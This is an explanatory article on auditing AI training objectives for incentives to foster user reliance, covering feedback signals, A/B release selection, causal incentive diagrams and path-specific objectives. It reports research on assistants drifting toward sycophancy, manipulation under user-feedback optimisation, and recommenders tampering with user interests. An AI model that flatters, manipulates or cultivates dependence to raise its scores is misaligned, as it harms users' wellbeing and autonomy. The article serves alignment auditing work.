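# Auditing training objectives for incentives that reward user reliance

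## How user behaviour becomes a training signal

Companies that run AI assistants record how people respond to them, including who pressed thumbs-up, who kept chatting and who came back the next day. Some companies train on these records or use them to decide which version of a model to release. Even when nobody at the company wants it, this can make an assistant drift towards behaviour that builds reliance, meaning a user's habit of turning to the assistant for a task, a decision or an emotional need. An audit looks for this in advance by examining the training objective, which here means whatever quantity the training process, or the choice between finished versions, pushes upwards, whether or not anyone has written it as a formula.

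A user who struggles every week to answer messages from someone they are dating might ask an assistant for help. The assistant can write each answer, ready to send, or it can work through one message with the user, explain why a given answer would be received well or badly, and leave the next one to them. The ready-made answer solves the immediate problem in seconds and probably earns a thumbs-up, and the user comes back for another when the next message arrives. The lesson takes effort and may feel like a lecture, and if it works, the user has one less reason to return.

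*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found the first pattern in real use, in an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. In one cluster, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, changed little or nothing, and came straight back for the next instruction. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those in which users handed over value-laden decisions or actions drew a higher share of thumbs-up than average. That comparison is only suggestive, since each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that taught them something. But the thumbs-up share was well below average where the transcript showed that users had already acted on the assistant's words, often with regret, so ratings seem to reflect harm that occurs before the user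 rates.

### From text prediction to reward

Developers first pre-train a large neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully. Developers then instill that tendency through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses to example prompts.

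Imitation gives little guidance on which of two acceptable answers is better, so developers collect preference comparisons. A paid rater reads two replies to the same prompt and picks one. Raters cannot read the millions of replies that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model (some papers call it a preference model), to predict what the raters would have picked. The usual form gives each reply *y* in a conversation *x* a single score *r(x, y)* and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

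$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

In reinforcement learning, the assistant then writes replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In practice, training uses several scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. The weights on these scores shape the model's final behaviour. Newer recipes also add synthetic examples that developers generate from written specifications, though Sharma and colleagues still give human feedback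 a central role.

None of this requires data from users, since the raters in the classic version are contractors who follow guidelines. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) give three reasons why developers have grown interested in feedback from users themselves in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. User feedback costs the company nothing to collect, optimising for satisfaction or engagement suits its commercial interests, and the data could help developers fit the assistant better to each person.

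User feedback, however, doesn't usually come in pairs that can be compared, because a user normally sees one reply and either reacts to it or doesn't. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta instead trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, so the team oversampled messages with hearts until they made up a tenth of its million examples.

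### Approval, engagement and retention

A user signal is any record of user behaviour that a developer uses in training or in choosing a model. The most familiar kind is an approval rating, such as a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart. Users usually give it within seconds of the reply, and it reflects how the reply looked at that moment. As Williams and colleagues point out, users may approve of an answer whose bad effects only appear later.

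Engagement signals measure how much people use the assistant, and they take minutes to observe. For example, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the team behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes a model trained to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. People continue because they liked the reply, because it was incomplete, or because they feel unable to stop, and the signal is the same in each case.

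Retention, meaning return visits, takes days to measure. Han and colleagues count users as retained if they are still active eight to fourteen days after their first day. By then a user may have read hundreds of replies, and it is very hard to tell which ones brought them back. Han and colleagues also warn that such long-term signals can be much harder for a reward model to predict.

Despite that difficulty, retention can still influence training, because developers can use a faster signal as a proxy for it. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. In their regression, a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of first-day replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that the user stayed, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are only correlations, since people who already like the product probably give more hearts, but they still influenced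 the choice of signal. An auditor who finds only an approval signal in the reward should therefore ask why the developer chose it.

The signals can also conflict. A reply that ends a conversation warmly may get a heart but lose the company twenty minutes of further chat. For the user with the dating messages, a ready-made script plausibly does well on approval and retention, while a patient lesson might do best on minutes spent. The behaviour an objective favours depends on which signal it contains, and the term "user feedback" doesn't specify the signal.

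### Four places where a signal can enter

User behaviour enters training most visibly through the reward. Han and colleagues trained their assistant on three reward models together, with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a further reward in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. Anyone with access to the training configuration can find such a term and its weight.

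A signal can also determine which examples the model imitates. In rejection sampling, developers take a real prompt, generate several candidate replies, score them all, and keep the best one as fine-tuning data if its score clears a threshold. Nie and colleagues used their predictions of continued conversation and thumbs-up as additional scores for ranking candidates. They had decided against using the predictions directly in reinforcement learning because they were too easy to exploit. The fine-tuning step that follows looks like plain imitation of good answers, but user behaviour has already influenced which answers counted as good.

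The third route is the instructions given to paid raters. Raters told to choose the more engaging reply will produce different comparisons from raters told to choose the more accurate one, even on the same pairs, and the reward model will learn the difference. Annotators for Meta's characters ranked replies by their "engaging-ness". The developer's interest in engagement enters this data through a guideline document, which an outside contractor may hold, rather than through clicks or visits. The Decoder, citing Business Insider, describes a similar case in which training materials from Alignerr, a data supplier to Meta, concerned chatbots that message users first, a feature aimed at raising engagement. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that an auditor might have to examine suppliers' training materials.

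The last place user behaviour enters is the choice between finished versions of a model. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the current model or a new candidate and compares the two groups. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in such tests. Nie and colleagues ran their tests for seven days, usually with 10% of traffic in each group, and judged candidates on two measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in the test window in which a user engaged at all, so it rises when people come back more often. Engagement depth is the average amount of engagement among those who engaged. The team used the tests to decide on releases, and also switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm because it produced better engagement.

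Someone who reads only the reward function will miss this fourth route. Even if the reward consisted only of rater judgements of accuracy, the company could still train five candidates, release the one whose users returned most, and build the next generation from it. Repeated over many generations, this selection is an outer optimisation process, slower than the ordinary training inside it. It can also optimise quantities that ordinary training cannot. Nie and colleagues note that their engagement metrics cannot be optimised directly, because there is no way to calculate how a small change in the model's parameters would change them. An A/B test can compare two versions on such metrics without that calculation in a week, or a little longer for a measure such as activity on days eight to fourteen.

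### Selection without intent

In each of these places, selection depends only on the score. If replies with a certain feature tend to score higher, training makes that feature more common, whether or not it caused the higher scores.

Han and colleagues found that messages containing the word "bye" were twice as likely to receive a heart as the average message, probably because people tend to give hearts as they end a conversation, which is when assistants write "bye". The reward model could not distinguish this correlation from a cause, so it scored replies containing "bye" highly, and training made them more common. "Bye" appeared in 0.72% of replies when predicted hearts had no weight in training, in 2.0% at a weight of 0.1, and in 2.8% at 0.3. Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the most strongly trained one sometimes said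 goodbye turn after turn to users who had typed gibberish. Nobody at Meta wanted this behaviour, and the scoring explains it without supposing that the model planned to collect hearts.

The same mechanism can favour reliance. Suppose a user has the same problem four times a month. An assistant that solves it each time gets four visits, while a version that teaches the user to solve it gets one. If users are equally happy with both and the company compares visits, it will choose the first version, whose behaviour then carries over into the next round of training. The engineers might sincerely describe the result as a more useful assistant. They might be right, but the number of visits can't confirm it, because it is the same whether people return for good help or because they never learned to manage alone.

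User behaviour could also reward teaching over reliance, since people who learn something may return with harder problems or trust a good teacher more. There is also some evidence that a conventional reward model does not simply reproduce the preferences seen in raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues took a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts, which they had designed to tempt an assistant into taking over a user's judgement or decisions. Picking from more replies barely changed how often the chosen reply did so. This is weak reassurance, because the prompts were synthetic, the automatic grader was noisy, and the preference model did not discourage the behaviour much either. Still, the result is a reason to examine each objective separately rather than assume that they all reward reliance.

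### What an audit of the objective asks

To audit a training objective, an auditor examines the selection process and checks whether a reply, or a whole version of the assistant, would score better if it made users more reliant and were otherwise unchanged. This check covers the reward terms and their weights, the data filtering rules, the rater guidelines and the release criteria. The auditor can do much of this work before the model exists. Auditing a model's goals, by contrast, requires a trained model. The auditor tries to infer its goals, for example from its behaviour in staged situations or the reasoning it writes before answering.

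Auditing a model and auditing its training objective can give different results. The assistant that wrote "bye" too often would probably pass an inspection for hidden aims, since it had only picked up a verbal habit, but checking where in conversations users gave hearts would have exposed the problem in advance. An objective can also favour reliance without the model trained on it ever learning the behaviour, so an auditor who finds an incentive still has to test the model.

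Williams and colleagues attribute manipulative behaviour to imperfect feedback, whatever method turns that feedback into updates, and they expect more powerful optimisers to make such behaviour more effective. An auditor therefore still needs to check whether the objective rewards user reliance when the training algorithm changes.

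## When reliance on an assistant is harmful

Almost everything useful about an assistant gives people a reason to rely on it, so an auditor can't reasonably object to every incentive to build reliance. Blind people, for example, rely on screen readers, programs that read the contents of a display aloud, and are better off for it. The auditor needs a way to identify reliance that leaves people worse off. Researchers have proposed several, but they often use the same word for quite different problems.

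### Kinds of reliance

Over-reliance means accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong, which can happen in a single use. A traveller who asks a chatbot about visa rules only once, and misses a flight because the answer was wrong, has over-relied on it.

A person has lost skill when they do a task worse alone than they used to, or than they would have with practice. This can happen even if the assistant never makes mistakes. An accountant might hand every reconciliation to a program that gets them all right, and find after three years that she can't do one herself.

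*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* describes emotional dependence in terms of how strongly a person relies on the conversation to manage distress and whether they keep control over their use. The paper also notes that people who use a chatbot for similar amounts of time may enjoy it casually or give it a central role in their emotional lives, so minutes of use can't identify emotional dependence. A person might need an hour with a chatbot every night to calm down without following any of its advice or losing any testable skill.

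Some people use chatbots compulsively, continuing even though they want to cut down. This often accompanies emotional dependence but can occur without it. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied Reddit posts and comments by people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots. Most of the cases the researchers could classify involved role-play or companionship, but 13 involved endless questions and answers. One of these users wrote that the thought of going back to Google made them anxious.

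Questionnaires often fail to separate these problems. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of "problematic AI use" and compared what each team said it was studying with what its questions covered. Seven of the studies in that comparison concerned excessive delegation of thinking to AI, but only two used questions that matched. One scale combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" with "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and a preference for finding information through ChatGPT. A person could score highly on it because they were addicted to ChatGPT, lonely or satisfied with the product. Another team borrowed seven questions from a scale for fast-food addiction.

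An auditor can learn little from a company's "dependence score" without reading the questions behind it. Emotional dependence and problematic use can be measured separately, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports them as different outcomes of a trial.

### The dispute over "addiction"

Some researchers think it is premature to call heavy chatbot use an addiction. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, and that research on chatbots hasn't provided it. They count at least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on criteria for substance use disorders, and warn that such scales can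 classify heavy but ordinary use as a disorder. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) raises a similar doubt about social media questionnaires that reduce all answers to one total score.

Survey data give some support to this worry. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 chatbot users that measured dependence with the survey team's own questionnaire and found light to moderate dependence in 76% of them. A label that applies to about three-quarters of users probably doesn't identify a disorder.

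Shen and colleagues offer their study partly as a reply to the critics. In UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the senior author, Dongwook Yoon, complains that some researchers deny the problem is real. The team analysed 334 Reddit entries from 14 forums, looking for symptoms that addiction researchers commonly use. Of the 197 entries that reported any symptom, 109 described preoccupation with the chatbot, 63 conflict with other parts of life, 45 an inability to cut down and 38 bad feelings when unable to use it. Some of these accounts seem to describe more than enthusiasm. One user kept deleting and reinstalling the app, had lost interest in old hobbies, and felt chest pain when doing anything else.

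The Reddit accounts are good evidence that some people suffer and can't easily stop. They can't show how common this is, because the team kept only entries by people who already thought they had a problem, and no clinician examined anyone. The team also didn't see tolerance in its usual sense of needing more and more time to get the same effect. Users more often spread their use to new conversations and new kinds of task.

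Onour Impram and Attila Szabo led a more sceptical review, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that their team examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Attachment in the strict sense requires that a person want to stay close to the other party, turn to it in distress, use it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffer when they are apart.

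The review itself draws on a thin base of 12 studies. The set is not exhaustive, two of the studies had not yet been peer reviewed, and the original search logs did not survive. The review also stops at 2025, before the Reddit study appeared. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) likewise found mostly weak evidence, placing 16 of 22 empirical records in a lower category of evidential weight and six in a moderate one. Researchers have therefore neither established chatbot addiction nor ruled it out.

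Those who favour an addiction framework also point to similarities between chatbots and established behavioural addictions. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* lists constant availability, rapid personal feedback and low social risk. These similarities are a reason to investigate, though a search engine has much the same features.

An auditor can leave this dispute open. A diagnosis may lead to treatment, so it should require a lot of evidence, but a developer can have good reason to change a training objective long before any user would qualify for a diagnosis. For example, a user who never learns to answer a date's messages without the assistant isn't ill, but might still be worse off.

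### Five hard cases

Most people would say that relying on a calculator or a screen reader is harmless, and that something has gone wrong when a language tutor's pupil enjoys every lesson but can't order a meal after two years. They would probably disagree about a companion app that a lonely person values, and about a programmer who can no longer work without a coding assistant. A usable criterion for harmful reliance should get the easy cases right and help explain the disagreement about the others.

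Unaided performance matters for skills the person wants to have, and the right comparison is with what they would otherwise have achieved. Measuring it would detect the harm to the programmer. Dagnino and colleagues see converging evidence that heavy delegation to AI goes with weaker skills and worse performance when the AI is unavailable, although two of the studies they cover reached contrasting results on actual skills. If unaided performance were measured for every skill, calculators would count as harmful too, because people who use them get rusty at long division. The measure also makes little sense for the screen reader, whose user couldn't read the display beforehand. A before-and-after test would miss the harm to the tutor's pupil, who has lost nothing but has learned less Spanish than a better teacher would have taught him.

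Whether reliance is harmful depends partly on what the user would have done otherwise. A companion app may be a gain for a lonely person who would have spent the evening staring at the wall, but a loss if she would have phoned her sister, and the company's usage records would look the same in both cases. The verdict also depends on which alternative the audit considers. A language app that doesn't make a pupil speak looks harmless compared with no tutor at all, since he might never have opened a textbook, but it looks bad compared with a version that made him speak. An audit should usually compare versions of the product, because that is the choice developers make.

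Difficulty in stopping is closer to what people mean by being hooked, but it is an ambiguous sign of harm. The blind user can't do without the screen reader, while the pupil could cancel his lessons tomorrow. Distress after a loss is also ambiguous, because people grieve for things that were good for them too. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play, users reacted with grief and anger. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens this reaction to withdrawal but adds that it may not be clinically diagnosable. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* describes a study of 25 Replika users in Norway in which even updates and technical glitches triggered grief.

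Repeated failure to cut down is a better sign, because the person has already decided they want to use the assistant less. Among the entries that Shen and colleagues collected, 28 included a rating of an attempt to quit or reduce use, with 13 attempts rated helpful and 15 unhelpful. This sign appears only in people who have tried to cut down, so it misses anyone who hasn't noticed a problem.

Another criterion, from research on drugs, is whether people come to want something more without liking it more. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) propose that this happens with drugs because use makes some people's brains more sensitive to them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) saw a similar pattern over a four-week trial. People found a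 relationship-seeking chatbot less engaging but became sadder when conversations ended.

Wanting without liking could be harmless by itself. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in healthy human relationships while attachment deepens, and they were more troubled that participants felt less understood over time. People want many dull but useful tools, such as calculators, without liking them. And the pattern doesn't apply to the language pupil, who likes his lessons as much as ever.

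Endorsement on reflection, meaning that people still approve of their reliance after thinking it over, works for more of the cases. The blind user and the calculator user would approve at once. The programmer might be glad to be rid of the drudgery of writing routine code by hand, or she might be ashamed of what she has forgotten. Outsiders disagree about whether her reliance is harmful because they don't know which of these she feels.

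The pupil would also approve, because he thinks he is learning Spanish. His approval should count only after he has seen a test result. The lonely person's answer might depend on whether someone asks her during a warm conversation or a week after her last one. She may also value the app partly because she has given up on finding friends. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) covers research suggesting that AI companions can improve a user's mental health while harming her real-world relationships. Whether the gain is worth the loss is largely up to the user, but she needs to know about both to decide well.

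### What return visits can show

Retention can rise because an assistant has become more helpful, so an auditor who treated every rise as a warning would penalise improvement. The auditor can still examine how retention rose. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes companion chatbots that unlock new abilities for users who interact more often, and others that appear to need the user to check on them every day. Shen and colleagues quote a message from the companion service Character.AI that warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". Each of these methods could raise retention without making conversations more useful.

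Shen and colleagues borrow a definition that calls design attention-capturing when it maximises time, visits or interactions "against the person's will". This covers the deletion message but not the tutor, whose pupil comes back gladly. A useful test is whether the feature would still bring people back if they understood how it worked. Correct answers would, but a tutor that kept its lessons easy because struggling pupils tend to cancel would probably lose the pupils who most wanted to learn once they knew why the lessons were easy.

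Some ways of encouraging reliance remain mixed. For example, someone who uses an assistant's ready-made dating messages may know that the messages teach them nothing. In such cases, the auditor has to find out what happens to users over time.

### A definition that can be tested

For the purposes of an audit, reliance counts as harmful dependence if both of these hold:

- Compared with a realistic alternative, it leaves the user worse off in some respect that matters to them.
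- Once they know what they lost and what they gained, they would not accept the trade.

Either condition can fail. To test the first, the developer specifies the alternative in advance, normally another version of the assistant that helps with the same problems, and runs an A/B test. When users start, the developer asks what they want to be able to do themselves and which parts of their lives they want to protect. Those answers determine what the developer measures later, which might include how users do on a task without the assistant, how much contact they have with friends, or what happens when they try to use the assistant less. To test the second condition, someone outside the product team shows users the results and asks for their verdict, preferably after a break from the assistant.

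Under this definition, relying on the calculator isn't harmful, because people gladly give up long division. Relying on the screen reader isn't harmful either, because its users are better off with it than with any realistic alternative. Relying on the tutor is harmful if pupils using a more demanding version learn more Spanish and the tutor's own pupils, on seeing this, wish they had used that version. Relying on the companion app or the coding assistant can be harmful for one user but not for another, which seems right.

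The definition works poorly for people who can't weigh the trade-off themselves, such as young children or someone in a severe mental health crisis, so someone else has to judge for them. An A/B test measures only differences between groups, and an average can hide a few badly affected users. An auditor should therefore look separately at people with a known reason for concern, such as those who said at the start that they were lonely.

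## What it means for an objective to contain an incentive

A training objective contains an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour would raise the quantity that the objective measures, given how users actually react. Whether the incentive exists depends as much on users' reactions as on the formula, but not on what the model knows or plans. For example, a score based on return visits contains an incentive to leave users untaught if untaught users keep coming back, but not if they get frustrated and quit.

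*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a pilot who has an incentive to move to a safe altitude. The safe altitude differs between an aeroplane and a helicopter, so it makes little sense to discuss the incentive without describing the aircraft. The paper uses incentives to predict behaviour, imperfectly, without knowing how a system works inside. The prediction assumes only that the system is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goal. This is a large assumption for a trained model, which may never learn a behaviour that its objective rewards.

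### Decisions, chance and reward

Researchers often look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, a graph with three kinds of node. A decision node stands for a choice the system makes. A chance node stands for something in the world that the system doesn't set directly, such as a user's mood. A reward node stands for a quantity the objective adds up. An arrow into a decision node shows what the system can observe before choosing. Any other arrow means that one thing affects another. The arrows never form a loop.

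Carey and colleagues use the example of a lecturer who cares about test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects results, so the lecturer may have a reason to control attendance. Illness among the students also affects attendance, but putting the lecture online doesn't affect illness. The lecturer therefore has no incentive to control illness, even if being able to control it would be useful.

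A system can have an incentive to control a variable only if the arrows in the diagram lead from its decision, through that variable, to a reward. An older definition required only that the system would gain from being able to set the variable at will. Carey and colleagues point out that, under that definition, a chess program always has an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even when the program cannot cause this.

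Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call the stricter version an instrumental control incentive. Let *D* be the decision, *X* the variable, *U* the total reward and *o* whatever the system observes before it decides. A policy is a rule for choosing a decision from an observation. There is a control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy π\*, there is some observation *o* that can occur and some alternative decision *d* for which

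$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o]$$

The right-hand side is the reward the system expects when it follows its optimal policy. The left-hand side is the expected reward when the system makes the same decision but *X* takes the value it would have had under *d*. If this swap changes the expected reward, the decision raises or lowers the reward through its effect on *X*.

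If the graph lacks a path, there is no control incentive, whatever the numbers are. If there is a path, some numbers consistent with the graph would produce an incentive, but the real numbers might not.

The result also rests on assumptions that an auditor should check. It covers a single decision, whereas an assistant makes thousands, so the analyst has to hold the assistant's later behavior fixed and examine one reply at a time. It also assumes that the system's policy is optimal and that the arrows are right. The assumption about the arrows is probably the weakest in practice, because an analyst who forgets one can wrongly clear an objective.

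### A diagram for an assistant

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) shows how easily an analyst can overlook an incentive. It starts with a simple diagram of a news recommender. The recommender sees a record of the user's recent clicks, recommends an article, and earns a reward based on how the record changes.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records for the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The simple diagram can't represent this difference, so Kasirzadeh and Evans add a hidden variable for each user's interests. They also add an arrow from the recommendation to the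 user's later interests, because what people read can change what they care about.

With those additions, a path runs from the recommendation through the user's interests and later clicks to the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans accept the paths that run only through the recorded clicks, since getting good recommendations clicked is the system's job. They call tampering with the user "learnable" if the system could increase its expected reward by shifting the user's interests. A trained system "exploits" this opportunity if it sometimes makes recommendations it wouldn't have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't change the user's interests. In their simulation, a standard learning algorithm exploited the opportunity.

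An assistant needs a hidden variable for the same reason. Two people might each copy a ready-made reply to a date, word for word. One of them writes perfectly good messages but is in a hurry, and the other has no idea what to say. The logs look the same, but the second person is more likely to need help again tomorrow. In the assistant's diagram, the hidden variable is the user's state, which here mainly means whether they can write such a message themselves. Two of the paths are:

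$$\text{response} \rightarrow \text{rating now}$$

$$\text{response} \rightarrow \text{user's state} \rightarrow \text{next visit} \rightarrow \text{later ratings}$$

The second path leads to a reward if the objective counts ratings over all visits, or the visits themselves, but not if it counts only the rating of the current reply. When the path does lead to a reward, the objective may contain an incentive to control what the user can do alone.

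*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind about training horizons. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come after it, so it creates control incentives over every later state and reward. If training credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of its likely usefulness, control incentives remain only over the current step. The paper also says that this change can't cure sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, because a flattering reply earns its reward in one step. In the assistant's diagram, the user's mood in the seconds before rating lies between the response and the rating, so even the shortest horizon leaves an incentive to influence that mood.

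The decision node can be a choice of which version to release, rather than a reply. When a company makes that choice by A/B test, the reward is whatever the test measures, such as return visits.

### Teaching or answering

In a hypothetical example of how much the horizon can matter, one version of the assistant teaches users to write their own messages, and another only supplies the answers. Users approve of the teaching version slightly more often, but they have less need to return to it.

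| | Teaches | Answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval at each visit, *a* | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Chance of another visit after each visit, *p* | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Expected visits per user, 1/(1−*p*) | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Expected approvals per user, *a*/(1−*p*) | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Every user makes a first visit, a fraction *p* make a second, *p*² make a third, and so on. The expected number of visits is therefore 1 + *p* + *p*² + …, which equals 1/(1−*p*). Multiplying this by the approval rate gives the last row.

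The teaching version gets a higher approval rate per visit, but the answering version gets more approvals per user. In an A/B test with 1,000 users in each group, the teaching version would collect about 1,600 approvals in 2,000 visits (80%), and the answering version about 2,500 in 3,333 (75%). An analyst who compares approval rates will release the teaching version, and one who compares total approvals will release the answering version. Both analysts have the same users and ratings, and neither has added an engagement term.

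A short horizon is enough to reverse the result. If the objective counts the current visit and at most one more, teaching earns 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 1.20, and answering earns 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 1.275.

The formal definition leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that the whole gap in return visits comes from what users did or didn't learn. A version of the assistant that always answers receives an expected 2.5 approvals per user. If it still answers on this visit, but the user's chance of returning is what it would have been after a lesson, the expected total falls to 0.75 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.0. The two sides of the inequality differ by half an approval, which is how much the objective rewards the assistant for not teaching the user on this visit.

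Short horizons aren't always safer, though this example might suggest they are. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives one example where a short horizon is safer and one where a longer horizon is. In the first, a system loses 100 points when it first exposes a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories, then gains 100 points each time it does so again, because he has come to like them. This produces a net gain only if the objective counts at least three steps. In the second, clickbait raises engagement at once but makes users trust the recommendations less. A system that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, and one that plans further ahead avoids it.

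The same could happen with the dating messages. If users eventually notice that they have learned nothing and quit, an objective that counts approvals over a year might favour teaching, even though one that counts them over a week favours answering. An auditor therefore can't rule out an incentive for reliance from an objective's time horizon alone.

### What the graph leaves out

The obvious objection to these diagrams is that they flag almost everything, because nearly every reply changes its reader a little and nearly every user signal depends on what that reader does next. The diagram for a company that sells screen readers and counts renewed subscriptions would have a path through its users too. The arrows also don't show how large an effect is or whether it is positive or negative. If lessons brought people back with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, the diagram would look the same, but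 teaching would win by 4.0 approvals to 2.5.

An auditor learns more from the absence of a path between user reliance and reward than from finding one. For example, if the only reward is an outside contractor's judgement of accuracy, and nobody consults usage data when choosing between versions, then return visits don't feed into the objective. An auditor can establish this without estimating anything.

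Where a path remains, someone has to estimate the sizes of the effects along it, and the diagram shows which effects to estimate. In the example, they are the effects of teaching on approval and on return visits. Teaching has a five-point lead in approval, and its users return with a probability of 0.5. The objective still favors answering if its users return with a probability above roughly 0.53, a difference of just over three percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, a developer would need roughly 4,000 users in each group, which is easy for a large company but hard for a small one.

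The developer needs to assign the two styles of reply at random rather than rely on ordinary usage logs, because people who ask for ready-made messages may differ from people who ask for advice in ways that also affect whether they come back.

### Removing the path through the user

If the incentive is large, the developer could try to change the objective so that the path through the user no longer counts. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to do this for variables it calls delicate, such as a person's political beliefs. A variable is delicate if it is hard to say which values deserve a reward and if deliberate influence could easily do harm.

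The method scores each action as if the delicate variable, here the user's beliefs, had developed as it would under some baseline, while everything else responds to the action as usual. The action may still change those beliefs, but the change doesn't affect its score, so no one has to specify which beliefs are good.

In one example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can clear it by pushing them into the river. An agent that simply maximises its points will push the person. A path-specific objective scores the short route as if the person were still blocking it, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route.

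The designer has to choose the baseline. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating what would happen under a policy the designer trusts, writing a rule for how the variable usually changes, or freezing it at its starting value. They consider simulation the most principled option, but it needs a good simulator.

They tried all three on a simulated news recommender, treating users' interests as delicate. Each slowed the drift in interests without much loss of accuracy. None stopped it, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes a system safe only if the variable is what the paper calls stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm.

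A crude way to apply the idea to the choice between teaching and answering is to fix the chance of a return visit at 0.6 whatever the assistant does. Teaching then earns 2.0 approvals, compared with 1.875 for answering. But this also removes any credit for bringing people back with good service, which Farquhar and colleagues want to keep. In their recommender, they treat users' interests as off limits but let the system build users' loyalty by serving them well. An assistant's developer can't separate loyalty from reliance in this way, because both show up as the same return visits.

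The developer would have to divide the gap in return visits, 0.7 against 0.5, into a part due to users not having learned and a part due to their liking quick answers. If the developer scores everyone as having learned, answering still scores higher when liking accounts for more than about 0.03 of the 0.2 gap. If the developer scores everyone as not having learned, the threshold is 0.02. So the result depends on a division that nobody observes directly, and to some extent on which baseline the developer picks.

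Experiments alone won't settle the division either. Farquhar and colleagues concede that, beyond a single time step, these effects can't be identified from experiments without further assumptions, though a simulator can supply them. Here, the calculation concerns a user who received the ready-made message but has the skill he would have gained from the lesson. A researcher could look for people who had learned the skill elsewhere, but they might differ from him in other ways.

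A developer also has to decide which parts of the user's mind to protect. A helpful reply works by changing what the user knows, so the developer can't treat the whole mind as delicate. They would have to pick something narrower, such as the ability to write a message unaided, and find a way to measure it. This seems feasible for a language tutor whose pupils take regular speaking tests, since the developer could forecast their scores under the existing course as the baseline. It seems infeasible for a general assistant that helps with tasks as different as filling in a tax form and coping with a break-up.

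The practical alternative is to exclude return visits, and anything that depends on them, from both training and the choice between versions of the assistant. This prevents return visits from creating an incentive to encourage reliance, but it also discards real evidence that people came back because the assistant had helped them.

### Leaving users free to change

Removing an incentive to change users is different from rewarding an assistant for keeping them as they are. In the ice cream example, if the person falls into the river by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short way. It has no reason to cause, prevent or undo the change. A penalty for any change in the user would apply to a successful lesson in writing messages, so it would favour the ready-made message, which leaves the user as unskilled as before.

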